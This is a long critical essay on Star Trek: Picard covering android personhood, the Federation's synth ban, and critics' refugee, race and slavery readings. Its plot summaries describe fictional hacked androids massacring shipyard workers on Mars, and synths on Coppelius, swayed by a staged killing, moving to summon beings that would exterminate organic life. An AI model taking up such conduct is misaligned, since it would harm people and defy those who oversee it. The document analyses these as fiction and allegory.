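# Star Trek: Picard and its synthetic life, synth bans and android rights

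## From Data's trial to the ban on synthetic life

*Star Trek: Picard* is an American science fiction series of thirty episodes in three seasons. Akiva Goldsman, Michael Chabon, Kirsten Beyer and Alex Kurtzman created it for the streaming service CBS All Access, which released the first season between 23 January and 26 March 2020. The service had become Paramount+ by the second season in 2022, and the last episode came out on 20 April 2023. Patrick Stewart plays Jean-Luc Picard, the starship captain of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), who is now old and living in retirement at his family's vineyard.

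The story opens in 2399, fourteen years after the Federation, a union of planets that includes Earth, outlawed synths. This is the series' word for androids, whether mechanical labourers or beings of artificial flesh and blood. Picard spent his career in Starfleet, the Federation's exploration and defence service. The makers had the refugee politics of their own decade in mind, but the ban also fits awkwardly with Star Trek's earlier history, because a Starfleet court had refused to let Starfleet own an android twenty years before the ban.

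### The hearing on Data

That case is the subject of "The Measure of a Man", a *Next Generation* episode by Melinda Snodgrass that first aired on 13 February 1989. Data, an android, is a lieutenant commander on Picard's ship. Bruce Maddox, a roboticist, comes aboard with orders to take Data apart and learn how to build more androids like him. Maddox is not sure he can put Data back together, so Data refuses, and then resigns. Maddox replies that Data is Starfleet's property and so cannot resign. Phillipa Louvois, the local legal officer, at first agrees with Maddox, citing a law that Trekipedia's *The Measure of a Man* describes as three hundred years old.

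Picard demands a hearing. Louvois makes him speak for Data and orders William Riker, Picard's first officer, to argue for Maddox. Riker does not believe the case but presents it anyway. He has Data bend steel with his bare hands, removes Data's forearm, and then switches him off (DeCandido, *Star Trek* rewatch, 2011). Riker argues that a man built Data's hardware and wrote his software, and that Data exists to serve human needs. He tells the court that "Pinocchio is broken" (TrekCore, *Episode Quotes*).

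Picard concedes that Data is a machine but argues that this does not matter, because humans are machines of another kind and parents do not own the children they make. He then asks Maddox what sentience requires, and Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Entropia's *Data and the nature of sentience* reproduces the exchange. Picard easily establishes intelligence, because Maddox admits that Data can learn and cope with new situations. To establish self-awareness, Picard asks Data what he is doing. Data answers that he is taking part in a hearing on whether he is a person or property, and that his right to choose, and perhaps his life, depend on the outcome.

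Consciousness is harder to prove. The Companion credits Picard with proving all three criteria, but DeCandido counts only two. DeCandido is right, because Picard never shows that Data is conscious. He asks what Data would be if he met the third test even in the smallest degree. *If a robot is conscious, is it OK to turn it off?*, in The Conversation, draws a distinction that helps to explain why he stops there. Access consciousness is having information available to guide what one says and does, while phenomenal consciousness is what experience feels like. People with blindsight report seeing nothing on one side, yet can pick up a pen there when asked. Everything Picard can put before a court is evidence of access consciousness, and an android with no inner life could have given Data's testimony word for word.

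The argument that bears most on the later series comes from Guinan, who runs the ship's bar. In a speech that TV Tropes' *Star Trek* gives at length, she tells Picard that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" who do the dirty work. She says that if Maddox succeeds, there will be an army of Datas whose welfare nobody will have to think about. Picard calls this slavery. He then argues in court that although one Data is a curiosity, thousands would be a race, and later generations will judge the Federation by how it treats them. Guinan's argument doesn't require proof that Data is conscious, because it is about how people will use a class of workers once the law calls them things.

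Louvois then rules that Data is a machine but that Starfleet does not own him. She says she does not know whether he has a soul, or whether she has one, and that he must have the freedom to explore that question himself. She begins by calling Data "it" and ends with "he", which Roblin, in *From Humans to Androids to Holograms*, reads as an implicit recognition of a person. That may be right, but the change of pronoun is not legally binding. Louvois does not rule that Data is sentient, and she sets no test that anyone could apply to the next android.

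The next android is Lal, whom Data builds as his daughter in "The Offspring" (1990). Admiral Haftel of Starfleet wants to take her away for study, and Data refuses as her parent. Haftel then orders him to give her up, but Picard countermands the order. The quarrel ends only because Lal starts to feel emotion, a symptom of her brain collapsing. She tells Data that she loves him as she dies, and he takes her memories into his own brain, as *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch* (2012) recounts. Ex Astris Scientia's *Artificial Lifeforms*, a fan analysis, finds it odd that Haftel could make much the same demand as Maddox so soon after Louvois's ruling. The demand is less odd if her ruling applied only to Data and not to androids in general.

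Data dies in the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002), when he sends Picard to safety from an enemy ship and destroys it with himself aboard. The one android with a court judgment in his favour is therefore gone before the Federation starts mass-producing androids.

### From Mars to Coppelius

Nobody could build another Data, but Maddox and his colleagues at the Daystrom Institute, a research centre, could build the A500, a humanoid labourer. Memory Alpha, the largest fan-written Star Trek encyclopedia, describes it as strong enough to tear titanium by hand but unable to interact meaningfully with people. Many A500s worked at Utopia Planitia, the Starfleet shipyards on Mars. They apparently all had the same male face, with a code on the forehead to tell them apart, and between shifts the yards stored them in groups of twelve, according to BreezeWiki. Their human workmates called them "plastic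 people".

In the early 2380s, the sun of the Romulans, a secretive people and long rivals of the Federation, was about to explode. Picard persuaded Starfleet to evacuate them, and most of the rescue depended on the yards. Memory Delta puts the number at risk at 900 million and the planned fleet at ten thousand ferries, while a Memory Alpha timeline lists twenty thousand ships.

The Zhat Vash, a secret order inside Romulan intelligence, exists to prevent advanced synthetic life. Its members had found the Admonition, an ancient recorded message on a planet among eight stars, and took it as a warning from a dead civilisation that synthetic minds would destroy whoever built them. Trekking with Dennis' *Star Trek* describes a flashback in the episode "Broken Pieces" that shows the order on that planet fourteen years before the main story. One of those present, Oh, was half Romulan, passed as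 a Vulcan and rose in Starfleet Security. She planned to give the Federation a reason to outlaw synths.

An attack on Mars on 5 April 2385 led to the ban. It was First Contact Day, the holiday for humanity's first meeting with aliens, and only a skeleton crew was at work. According to a Memory Alpha entry, an A500 known as F8 used a console at one station to set off a security alert, killed the crew and then killed himself. Other A500s did similar damage elsewhere, and Mars's defence network, which the saboteurs had hacked, helped to destroy the yards. The attack killed 92,143 people, according to the fan-wiki article *Mars*. It also destroyed the rescue fleet and set fire to the atmosphere, which was still burning in 2399. Investigators blamed a fatal code error in the A500 operating system.

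The Federation banned synths and abandoned the Romulan rescue, which fourteen member species had threatened to leave over if it continued. Picard threatened to resign unless the evacuation went on, and Starfleet accepted his resignation. *The End Is The Beginning* notes that Starfleet also dismissed his deputy, Raffi Musiker. Raffi already suspected that Romulan spies were behind the fleet's destruction. Picard objected that Romulans would hardly destroy a fleet on its way to save Romulans, a point StarTrek.com's *Recap* calls salient. Five episodes later, viewers learn that the Zhat Vash feared synths more than the supernova.

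In 2399 a young woman called Dahj comes to Picard for help. She does not know that she is a synth, grown from what remained of Data. Romulan assassins kill her in front of Picard. Agnes Jurati, a Daystrom scientist, tells him that androids like Dahj are made in pairs, and he goes looking for her twin.

The twin, Soji, works on a captured Borg ship. The Borg are a collective of beings whose implants join them into one mind, and they absorb others by force, a process called assimilation. This ship has lost its link to the collective, and Romulans now run it as a salvage site. The former drones aboard, called xBs, have been disconnected from the collective, and many have had their implants removed. Soji is there as an anthropologist, and Rosen (2021) describes her work as helping the xBs recover the identities they had before assimilation. She does not know that her own memories are false. Maddox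 made the twins in hiding, gave them invented pasts and sent them out to learn what was really behind the ban.

A Zhat Vash agent, Narek, seduces Soji, uses her dreams to find out where she came from and tries to kill her. She escapes and reaches her home planet, Coppelius, with Picard. Maddox and Altan Soong, the son of Data's creator, had built a colony of synths there. Oh had forced the Admonition into Jurati's mind, and one of the synths, Sutra, reads it there. She finds that it was never meant for Romulans or humans. *I noticed a little turbulence* (2020), a review of the episode, points out that the message was for synthetic minds and that organic minds had been breaking under it. In it, an alliance of synthetic beings from outside the galaxy offers to come when called and to protect synths by exterminating the organic life that threatens them.

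With 218 Romulan warships on the way, the synths decide to call. Soji helps to build the beacon and switches it on. Picard, who is dying, flies out with Jurati to delay the Romulans and to show Soji that some organic people will risk their lives for hers. Riker arrives with a Starfleet fleet, Soji shuts the beacon down, and the Romulans withdraw. The Federation takes Coppelius under its protection and repeals the ban. (Picard dies and wakes in an artificial body.)

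The Zhat Vash came very close to causing what they feared. Without the ban and the warships, the synths of Coppelius would have had no motive to build a beacon. But the danger was also real, because the rescuers the beacon was meant to summon existed, and Soji opened a portal to them.

### What the ban forbade

Characters mention "the ban" all season but rarely explain its terms. According to Memory Alpha, which gives the fullest account, the Federation prohibited the creation of new synths, dismantled every working android and halted all research.

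The ban clearly prohibits making synths, and everyone in the story acts accordingly, but its effect on research is less clear. In "Remembrance", the first episode, Jurati tells Picard that her division may still study, publish and run simulations, but may not build anything. So either "halted all research" is too strong, or the Federation at least tolerated theoretical work. Any work that needed a functioning synthetic brain did stop.

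The hardest question is whether a synth's mere existence was illegal, and the evidence is circumstantial. Metawitches' *Star Trek* (2020), a recap of the episode "Nepenthe", takes it as settled that Soji is an illegal being as soon as she enters Federation space. It predicts that Starfleet would at best put her in a drawer beside B-4, an earlier android whose parts are stored at Daystrom. The dismantling of the A500s supports that reading. So does a crime revealed in "Broken Pieces": some years after the ban, a Starfleet captain killed two visitors from Coppelius under secret orders. But those orders came from Oh, an infiltrator, so the killings are poor evidence of what the law required. By contrast, Riker, a reserve officer who knows the service well, sees no danger in asking Starfleet to help Soji. Most likely, the lawmakers wrote a rule for equipment, to stop production and scrap existing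 units, and never considered a synth like Soji, who had a name and a doctorate.

Oddly, the law also left out holograms, which are programs with bodies of projected light and force. Starfleet's archive has a holographic guide in the first episode, and Rios, the pilot Picard hires, has five emergency holograms on his ship. Ex Astris Scientia notes that holograms are at least as capable as androids and suggests they may have been spared because a hologram depends on a projector that someone else can turn off, whereas an android moves about on its own. That reason would fit a safety measure against machines that nobody can stop, but it fits a ban on artificial minds less well, because some holograms plainly have minds. In the series *Voyager*, an arbitrator had granted a holographic doctor an author's rights over his novel while declining to call him a person. *Synthetic Diplomacy*, a Modiphius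 adventure for the Star Trek role-playing game, raises the questions of what the ban did to that doctor and whether it covered anything beyond research into new synths.

Memory Alpha compares the ban on synthetic life with Earth's earlier ban on genetic engineering, which also outlawed a whole technology after one catastrophe, the Eugenics Wars.

In "Nepenthe", we learn that the ban kept doctors from curing Thad, the son of Riker and his wife, Deanna Troi. Thad invented twelve languages and never settled on a planet until he was ill. He had mandaxic neurosclerosis, a rare disease caused by a silicon-based virus. The known cure required culturing the infected cells in an active positronic matrix, the kind of circuitry that Data's brain ran on. Thad fell ill after the ban, when no active matrix was left and nobody had permission to make one. He died, and his parents kept his room as it was.

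Reactor's *Baby steps…* (2020) treats Thad's death as an unintended consequence, which is fair, but the death also reflects how the Federation drafted the law. A ban only on building synthetic people would still have allowed the use of a matrix to grow cells. This ban covered the matrix itself, with no medical exemption, and nobody added one during the years of Thad's illness. Metawitches finds it hard to believe that two famous officers could not use their influence, and suspected at the time that Thad was secretly alive, a possibility the season never takes up. If the only active matrices before the ban were inside working androids, the old cure may have relied on using an android's brain, and Thad's doctors would have needed to know whether the android could refuse. Troi does not mention this complication.

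### Why Louvois's ruling did not help, and why the ban ended

Giant Freakin Robot's *Picard Ruins Star Trek's Most Powerful Moment* argues that the series betrays the 1989 episode, in which Picard warned a court about armies of disposable androids. The article complains that Starfleet then built such an army, and that Picard, who opposed the ban from the start, had not objected to the androids' labour.

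The defence would be that the A500s were not like Data. They would probably have failed Maddox's test of self-awareness, and the Federation had always used unthinking robots. In *Voyager*, the engineer B'Elanna Torres calls such robots servants and says Data is the only sentient artificial being in her society. The Modiphius writer suggests this stayed true for so long because Federation scientists did not know how to make a sentient machine on purpose, and the known cases had arisen by accident or outside the Federation.

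This defence is weaker than it seems. If sentience arises by accident, the builders of the A500 could not be sure it wasn't sentient. Picard had already faced that problem in "The Quality of Life" (1992), where small repair robots called exocomps began to protect themselves. He held that the crew had to examine any possibility, however slight, that they were alive. The crew investigated the exocomps, but there is no sign that anyone did the same for the A500s, either before the attack or after it, when there was an obvious need to find out what had happened inside them. Ex Astris Scientia says their destruction would have been a clear case of genocide "had they already been acknowledged as lifeforms". Louvois had left Data free to explore what he was, but the A500s were in no position to raise that question for themselves.

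Strictly speaking, the ban did not contradict Louvois's ruling, because an existing android can have the right to choose even if making more is prohibited. Dismantling the existing synthetics conflicted with the ruling only if at least one of them was a person.

Memory Alpha attributes the repeal to Picard's proof that outsiders had hijacked the A500s, and TV Tropes likewise mentions the exposure of the Zhat Vash alongside the end of the ban. The Federation had based the ban on a supposed defect in synths that turned out to be sabotage, so the repeal corrected a factual error. Nobody on screen declares that a synth is a person or that no one may own one, and the stated grounds for repeal would not have protected Soji if the code error had been real.

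Even as a correction of fact, the repeal is incomplete. Saboteurs could turn the synthetic workers into weapons by reprogramming them, and a nervous legislator might think that a good reason to keep the ban. The same legislator would also have heard that synths had come within moments of summoning an exterminating fleet. The Federation repealed the law anyway, which looks like either a decision based on a principle that no character stated or the result of a rushed finale.

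The best evidence that the Federation acted on principle is its protection of Coppelius. Riker's fleet faced down the Romulans to protect the synths while the ban was still in force. Governments do not normally protect contraband, so the Federation was treating the colony as a people. But that was an act of foreign policy towards one planet of synths like Soji, who eat, sleep and bleed. Ex Astris Scientia concludes that no ethical reason remains to restrict synths of that kind, but that where to draw the line for less advanced machines is still unresolved. The A500s were less advanced machines, and the repeal did not help them because the Federation had already dismantled them.

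## Refugees, race and forced labour: how critics read the prejudice

Patrick Stewart went to his first meeting about *Star Trek: Picard* intending to turn the series down. In Fresh Air's *Patrick Stewart On His Return To 'Star Trek'*, he recalls explaining for half an hour why he was finished with the character, then listening to the producers' ideas for an hour and feeling tempted. He was attracted partly because they wanted to deal with current politics. Gene Roddenberry, who created Star Trek, had told him in 1987 that *The Next Generation* would avoid current politics.

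Stewart had the politics of Brexit and Donald Trump in mind. He told Variety, in an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *Patrick Stewart Didn't Want Picard to Be a Next Generation Sequel*, that the world of the older series had been "too perfect and too protected", and he wondered why the Federation and Starfleet had not changed since. In Spokane Public Radio's *Patrick Stewart Didn't Want To Reprise Captain Picard In A Post-Brexit World*, he said that the European Union had always seemed to him a step towards a real Federation of Planets, and that Britain's decision to leave made him angry and embarrassed. The Daily Beast suggested that *Picard* might be the most political show on television, though Stewart told Fresh Air that its politics were "very modestly done".

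The first season's images of Romulan refugees recall the Syrian refugee crisis. Alex Kurtzman said he would have found the subject difficult without his confidence in Michael Chabon's writing. Hanelle Culpepper, who directed the first three episodes, compared the Romulans to Muslims because "the actions of a few can drive people to stereotype the whole bunch".

Culpepper's comparison fits the synths better than the Romulans, because the synths suffered as a class for what some of them had done. When the Federation abandoned the rescue, it did not know that any Romulan had attacked it, and its dislike of Romulans came from a long rivalry.

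The Romulans and the synths needed different things, though critics often conflate them. The Romulans had lost their home and needed ships and somewhere to live, while the synths needed the Federation to lift its ban on them. After the attack on Mars, the Federation broke its promise to help the Romulans and used force against the synths.

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone with a well-founded fear of persecution. Soji, whom Romulan agents hunt because of what she is, comes closer to that definition than most of the people on the rescue ships, who are fleeing a supernova rather than persecution.

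### Vashti and the refugee reading

Conway and Leeder (2020) set out the refugee reading in detail in *Star Trek and human rights*, an essay for the Canadian Museum for Human Rights. They note that in Una McCormack's prequel novel, *The Last Best Hope*, the Federation has a High Commission on Refugees, an unsubtle copy of the United Nations body. The rescue ships are "Wallenberg class", apparently after Raoul Wallenberg, the Swede who saved tens of thousands of Hungarian Jews during the Holocaust. Hey Alma's *The Surprisingly Jewish Universe of 'Star Trek'* points out that Picard compares the mission to Dunkirk. Wallenberg is the closer match, because Britain went to Dunkirk mainly to rescue its own army, while the Romulans were foreigners and old enemies of the Federation.

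Roberta Pearson, a scholar of film and television, draws the moral that strong and wealthy states have a responsibility to migrants and refugees. In conversation with Djoymi Baker in their *Return and Renewal*, she also says that the echo of Brexit is deliberate. The closest parallel in the plot, though, is the member species' threat to leave the Federation over the rescue.

The fourth episode, "Absolute Candor", shows what happened on the planet Vashti to some of the Romulans who did get out. In a flashback, Picard arrives in a white suit at the hub where he has helped to settle hundreds of thousands of them. He has befriended Elnor, an orphan in the care of an order of warrior nuns, and reads *The Three Musketeers* to him. After the attack on Mars, Picard promises to return when he leaves, but he resigns from Starfleet and stays away for fourteen years.

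When Picard finally comes back, he finds poverty, ethnic strife and a bar with a sign that reads "Romulans Only". He tears down the sign and goes in. Tenqem Adrev, a former senator, accuses him of misleading the Romulans and taking advantage of them in a crisis, and tries to make him fight a duel. Elnor, now grown up, ends it by beheading Adrev. The sign recalls racial segregation, but the man it excludes is a retired admiral of the power that abandoned the people in the bar, so tearing it down is less noble than it looks.

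Conway and Leeder compare Picard with Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded UN peacekeepers in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. Ten years later, Dallaire went back and apologised to a stadium full of Rwandans. Picard apologises to the Romulans in similar terms, admitting that he "broke faith" with them. The comparison flatters Picard, because Dallaire stayed in Rwanda with the few troops he had left, while Picard resigned and went home to his vineyard. Mark Laherty, in Strange Horizons, calls the resignation self-righteous and argues that Picard could have stayed to help with the aftermath. Laherty adds that Picard does not work his own vineyard, while Raffi, who lost her career when he resigned, lives in a caravan in the desert.

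Conway and Leeder see the Romulans, the synths and the xBs as misunderstood and displaced, and all in need of protection and support. This describes Vashti well but fits the synths less well, because their colony on Coppelius supported itself and needed protection only from people who wanted to destroy it.

### Could the Federation have done this?

Some viewers did not believe that the Federation would abandon anyone. Keith DeCandido objects in *Jean-Luc as St. Jude* (2020), his review of "Absolute Candor", that "This is not what Starfleet has ever been". He points out that dozens of episodes open with a crew answering a distress call, and that Star Trek's heroes help even their enemies. The Dominion War in *Deep Space Nine* ended when one character offered to cure the enemy's leaders of a fatal disease.

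Pearson replies that fans who say this should watch the older series again. In *Deep Space Nine*, Starfleet gave up its values in desperation to win that same war. In *The Next Generation*, the Federation agreed to move a Native American community off its planet to satisfy a treaty with the Cardassians, a neighbouring power. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting under DeCandido's review, adds that earlier heroes always stopped Starfleet from going too far, but this time they failed.

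The reply is persuasive, partly because most of DeCandido's examples concern individual crews. A captain who answers a distress call spends a day and perhaps risks a ship. Evacuating a rival power's home system takes years of shipbuilding and the consent of member worlds. A government can lose its nerve over that even while its captains keep answering distress calls. However, none of the earlier lapses was on this scale.

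In *One More Adventure* (2020), an essay on the whole first season, Abigail Nussbaum accepts the Federation's decline as plausible and even the right story for Star Trek to tell. After a costly war, a terrorist attack and a scare about infiltrators, a liberal society might well turn inward. She questions the details, asking why the Romulans, who governed many star systems, needed help to rehouse the people of one. She also asks why the Federation decided that the synths had gone wrong when it was far more plausible that somebody had hacked them.

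That second doubt could have helped the story. Investigators who prefer to blame the suspects' nature are showing prejudice, and a season about the ban might have followed how they reached their finding. Nussbaum mainly complains that the series drops such questions as soon as it raises them. Most of the action takes place outside Federation space, and hardly anyone minds the ban. Jurati does, but her objection is that it put her out of work. Even Riker and Troi, who lost their son because of it, do not seem angry.

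Nussbaum also thinks that the unmasking of Oh, the Romulan agent who ran Starfleet Security, shifts the blame from the Federation to an "Outside Agitator". Greg Sanders, a reader of the essay, argues more broadly that false-flag plots turn attention from institutions to masterminds. The charge fits the last episodes, which barely explain how Oh rose so far or how many officers she corrupted. But Oh could not have passed the ban by herself. The Federation's members also chose to abandon the rescue, and its engineers had built a workforce of androids without her help. These events support a good case against the Federation, but the season never makes it.

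### The workers on Mars

The second episode opens among those androids, the A500s, on the day of the attack. Their human colleagues make jokes about them that the A500s do not seem to understand. In her Daily Dot recap, Gavia Baker-Whitelaw connects the scene to Data's hearing in "The Measure of a Man". Guinan's warning about an army of disposable workers had come true, and people treated the androids as subhuman before they feared them. Stewart recalled on Fresh Air that Whoopi Goldberg, who plays Guinan, suggested the word "slavery" for that older episode during a break in filming, and that everyone was happy to use it.

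The human workers' contempt for the A500 androids on Mars is part of the evidence for a racial reading. They mock a colleague with a human face and assume that he feels nothing, as racists have done to people, whatever the A500s can actually feel. But the series presents the A500s as apparently not sentient, and if so, the android they mock only appears to be a victim.

In *Bibliophilia & Anarchism in Star Trek*, María Angeles Castro and Javier Sethness Castro go further, describing the attack on Mars as a rebellion by overexploited workers against what amounted to enslavement. The plot rules this out, because the Zhat Vash had hacked the androids. The A500s chose neither to work in the shipyard nor to destroy it. The shipyard's operators used them for labour, and the Zhat Vash then used them for an attack that destroyed them too. That is at least as bleak as a slave rebellion, and it leaves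 the androids with no cause of their own.

The title of McCormack's novel also alludes to slavery. It comes from Abraham Lincoln's December 1862 message to Congress, which argued for emancipation as a way to save the Union: "We shall nobly save, or meanly lose, the last best hope of earth." Laherty explains the source but denies that either the novel or the series is about slavery, even though androids do unpaid labour on Mars. He concedes only that the speech has a considerable influence on the story. In the novel, the hope is the rescue of the Romulans.

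Laherty is right about the plot. No character makes the A500s' labour an issue, and Picard sets out to save Soji, who was never made to work in a shipyard. Being "unpaid" is also a poor test of slavery in the Federation, which claims to have outgrown capitalism. The important difference between the human workers and the androids was that the humans could leave. Data's case began when he tried to resign, but there is no sign that an A500 could want to.

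The season asks whether synthetics are good or evil, but a comment under Nussbaum's essay, apparently her own reply to a reader, says it should have asked whether anyone may enslave intelligent beings because they were made for a task. The comment points out that Rios's holograms run his ship and nobody wonders what they would do if they had a choice.

Adamczyk (2021), in *Human Labor in Popular Science Fiction about Robots*, interprets the main plot in terms of labour. The word "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour, and Adamczyk argues that stories about robots often accustom audiences to judging machines by what they contribute. Following the philosopher Hannah Arendt, he counts physical toil, the making of lasting things and political action as contributions. On this view, Picard and the Zhat Vash seem to be opposites but share an underlying belief that androids exist to provide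 something.

For Picard's side, Adamczyk relies on a speech in the finale. Picard says that the synths "have life" but that "no one is teaching them what it is for", and that "to be alive is a responsibility". Adamczyk interprets this as a duty to give something to the universe. But the synths are about to summon beings who will exterminate everyone else, so Picard surely means the responsibility that any person has towards others, which nobody would assign to a tool. Adamczyk himself says that Picard regards the androids as sentient beings with a right to live and control over their own destiny, which is hard to reconcile with valuing them for their output.

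Adamczyk's evidence about the Romulans is weaker. He cites a conversation in the second episode about how Romulans avoid androids and artificial intelligence and use computers only for numerical functions, but this shows that they have given up the benefits of such machines out of fear. He also observes that Narek lets Soji live while she is a source of information, but Narek wants that information in order to destroy her home, and he doesn't think synths have anything to contribute. Adamczyk's argument would work much better against the Federation, which valued the A500s for their labour and scrapped them when they became a danger.

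### A prejudice with a real threat behind it

Racists invent or exaggerate the danger they claim to fear, but in *Picard* the deaths on Mars were real, and so were the destroyers the beacon would have summoned. The review *I noticed a little turbulence* called it disappointing that the synths turned out to be evil. Nussbaum is harsher, arguing that Soji had an alternative to mass murder because Picard had offered to evacuate the colony and plead its case with the Federation. By agreeing to the beacon, she did what the bigots had predicted all season.

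There is a good answer in the case of Mars, where the people who feared synths arranged the attack themselves, much as antisemites forged *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* to prove a Jewish conspiracy. The Zhat Vash sincerely believed in the danger, but so have many persecutors. Gordon B, another commenter on Nussbaum's essay, likens a hijacked synth to a person whom the Borg have assimilated. He argues that if Starfleet can rehabilitate the person, it has less excuse for a draconian ban on synths.

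The beacon is harder to excuse, since nobody hacked Soji. Castro and Sethness Castro point out that the colony accepted the plan after Sutra, who wanted to send the signal, sacrificed another synth, Saga, and let the others believe that organic visitors were to blame. The synths therefore chose extermination after a staged killing, just as the Federation had chosen the ban after a staged attack. Anyone who excuses the Federation because Oh deceived it should make some allowance for the synths too, but only some, because they were planning to kill everyone.

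The comparison with slavery holds up better against this objection than the comparison with race. Slaveholders had reason to fear revolts because they kept slaves. The beacon was also a danger that grew out of oppression, and such a danger is a poor argument for more oppression.

Neither comparison accounts for the difference in power, since no human minority has ever been able to end all other life by sending a message. Nussbaum notes in a footnote that synths could still do this after the repeal. She calls the situation untenable, and she is right that the finale ignores it. But the threat came from a particular device and a message that explained its purpose, so the Federation could outlaw the device. Governments forbid people to build bombs without outlawing everyone who could learn how. A ban on synths would punish all of them for what a few might build, which is the injustice Culpepper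 described.

### Immigration detention in season two

The second season, from 2022, addresses prejudice openly instead of through allegory. Picard and his crew find that someone has changed history, replacing the Federation with a human empire called the Confederation. According to Castro and Sethness Castro, its main holiday is Eradication Day, when it publicly executes "dissidents, alien sympathizers, and terrorists". To undo the change, the crew travels back to Los Angeles in 2024, only two years after the season's release.

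Rios is injured on arrival and ends up in a free clinic. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) raid it, rough him up and arrest him. He has no papers because he comes from more than three centuries in the future. *How 'Star Trek: Picard's Dystopia Connects To Our Current-Day Problems* treats the raid as a depiction of what ICE really does, and compares the season's tent city to the homeless encampments that Los Angeles was then clearing.

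Unlike the synths, the detained migrants in these scenes don't need to be read as an allegory. They also have no secret weapon, so a viewer cannot reply that the authorities had good reason to fear them. But the scenes leave out the doubt about whether Data was a person, which made his case difficult. The ICE officers lock Rios up even though they don't doubt that he is a person.

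## What makes an android a person in season one

The first season of *Picard* explores whether a synth is a person through what happens to three characters, rather than through a court case like the one Picard once argued for Data. Soji finds out that she is a synth, Data asks Picard to end his life, and Picard dies and wakes in an artificial body. Their stories suggest four tests of personhood (feeling, choice, mortality and continuity of mind), and a being can pass one and fail another.

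### Soji's false past

In "The Impossible Box", the sixth episode, Soji still thinks she is human. She calls her mother every day, and Narek remarks that the calls always last exactly seventy seconds. She falls asleep again on the next call, then scans her childhood keepsakes and finds that everything she owns is 37 months old, according to StarTrek.com's *Recap*. After Narek uses her recurring nightmare to find her home planet, he tells her that she is "not real" and locks her in a room to die.

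In her nightmare, Soji sees a doll in pieces, with a torso, a head and a pole for an arm. Rosen compares it with B-4, the android lying in a drawer at Daystrom. The doll's eyes are open and focused, unlike B-4's, which stare at nothing, and Rosen argues that a being able to witness and assess its own making must be a person. That doesn't follow, since a machine could inspect its own blueprints without feeling anything. But viewers see the nightmare through Soji's eyes and so know that she is terrified, which is a kind of evidence Picard could not give a court about Data.

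In Soji's case, the test of personhood is feeling. Her distress at losing her childhood is real, even though the childhood is false. True memories can't be the test because she has no earlier self to recover, although her own work with the xBs (former Borg drones) depends on such memories.

Emotion is an awkward test of personhood for Star Trek because it would mean that Data was not a person when Picard defended him. Data had no emotions until he received an emotion chip in the film *Star Trek Generations* (1994).

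The finale puts more weight on choice. Soji tells Picard, who is under house arrest on Coppelius, that organic people have so far made all the life-and-death choices for synths, and she implies that the beacon is the only option left. In Metawitches' account of the scene, Picard answers that saying she has no choice is a failure of imagination. He is blaming her, which makes sense only if she could do otherwise.

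Altan Soong, who helped make the synths, is less respectful. When he learns that Sutra, whom he regards as a daughter, had a part in Saga's death, he uses a device to drop her to the ground mid-conversation. Metawitches cannot tell whether the device is an off switch or a weapon, but objects that Soong has no regard for the synths' control over their own bodies. He treats Sutra much as Riker treated Data at the hearing, when Riker switched him off to make him look like a machine.

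### Data asks to die

After Picard dies, his mind briefly enters a simulation, where he meets Data. This Data consists of memories that the original copied into B-4 before his death in *Nemesis*, according to StarTrek.com's *Recap* of the finale. Data asks Picard to terminate him. When Picard asks whether he wants to die, Data answers, "Not exactly, sir." He wants to live, "however briefly, knowing that my life is finite", because peace, love and friendship are precious only if they cannot last (Reel World Theology, *Et in Arcadia Ego Part 2 Star Trek Picard S1E10*). After waking, Picard does as Data asked. Data's face withers as if from age, and he crumbles to dust.

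Norgard (2024), in *Artificial Life, Divinity, and Mythology in Star Trek*, connects the scene with Greek myth, where gods are "deathless and ageless" and humans are neither. The dawn goddess Eos has Zeus make her lover Tithonus immortal, but he keeps ageing until he can only babble, and she locks him away. Odysseus turns down immortality with the goddess Calypso so he can go home to his mortal wife. Chabon, who ran the first season of *Picard*, had already co-written the story for a short Star Trek episode called "Calypso", about a ship's computer that falls in love with a castaway. For Norgard, dying is the ultimate measure of humanity, so Data finally gets his wish to be more like a human.

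Data's speech, however, is about what gives a human life meaning, not who counts as a person. Mortality gives strange results as a test of personhood. The synths Picard dies to protect might fail it, since the Admonition describes synths as creations that "do not age, or become sick, or die". Someone who took a drug that stopped ageing would also fail it, but would surely still be a person.

Data's right to choose better explains the scene in which he asks Picard to end his life. In a 1989 episode, Data refused to let Maddox take him apart, and in both cases Picard accepts Data's decision. Still, Picard never asks whether Data would like a body with a limited lifespan, although Picard is about to get one himself.

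That contrast bothered several critics. The Escapist's critic found the talk about mortality beautiful until the episode brought Picard back to life. A writer for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, in lockdown in spring 2020, had a more basic complaint. At a time when people were praising 90-year-old women for giving up their ventilators to younger patients, the writer asked "why is it so good to die?" and whose interests the deaths of old people serve. The writer traced the theme to Chabon, whose elderly father was dying while he wrote the season. The writer also pointed out that the series presents a good death as right for everyone but postpones Picard's because he is the title character.

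### Picard in the golem

Picard wakes in a golem, an artificial body that Soong had been developing for himself. It looks exactly like Picard's old body, including the wrinkles. It has no enhancements and will last about as long as he would have lived without his brain disease. Picard first asks, "Am I real?" Soji, whom Narek had told she wasn't real, says that of course he is. Picard then asks whether they have made him immortal.

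Whether the android Picard is still Picard depends on continuity of mind. Chabon, whom Norgard quotes, said that an android Picard "has to be Picard still" because the season's theme is that all life has value. That theme doesn't establish his conclusion, because the being in the golem could be a person with every right Picard had and still be somebody new who remembers Picard's life.

In his 2020 *Christian Research Journal* review, *Star Trek: Picard and Transhumanism*, Robert Velarde denies both that the golem is a person and that it is Picard. He asks whether a transferred mind is the original or merely mimics it. If technicians can copy a mind and leave the original running, the two look like different people once they have different experiences. Velarde concludes that Picard will from now on be a synthetic copy of the man he was.

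The finale avoids this puzzle for Picard, since his old body is dead and there is only one golem, but not for Data. Data copied his memories into B-4 while he was still alive, so for a time the original and the copy both existed. The Data in the simulation is therefore the sort of copy that Velarde describes, yet Picard greets him as his old friend and nobody asks whether he is. If the copy is a different person, then Picard has switched off a stranger with Data's memories and has not given Data the death he wanted.

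Velarde's argument about personhood is weaker. He recalls that Louvois called Data a toaster before the hearing, and he thinks she was essentially right. He argues that anything people design and manufacture is a product, even if it has a cloned human body and a human mind. But he also believes that God created human beings, so having a maker cannot be what disqualifies an android. He thinks personhood depends on an immaterial soul, which God gives and technology cannot transfer. Readers who share that belief have a reason to deny that the golem is a person. For other readers, Velarde has shown only that androids have an unusual origin.

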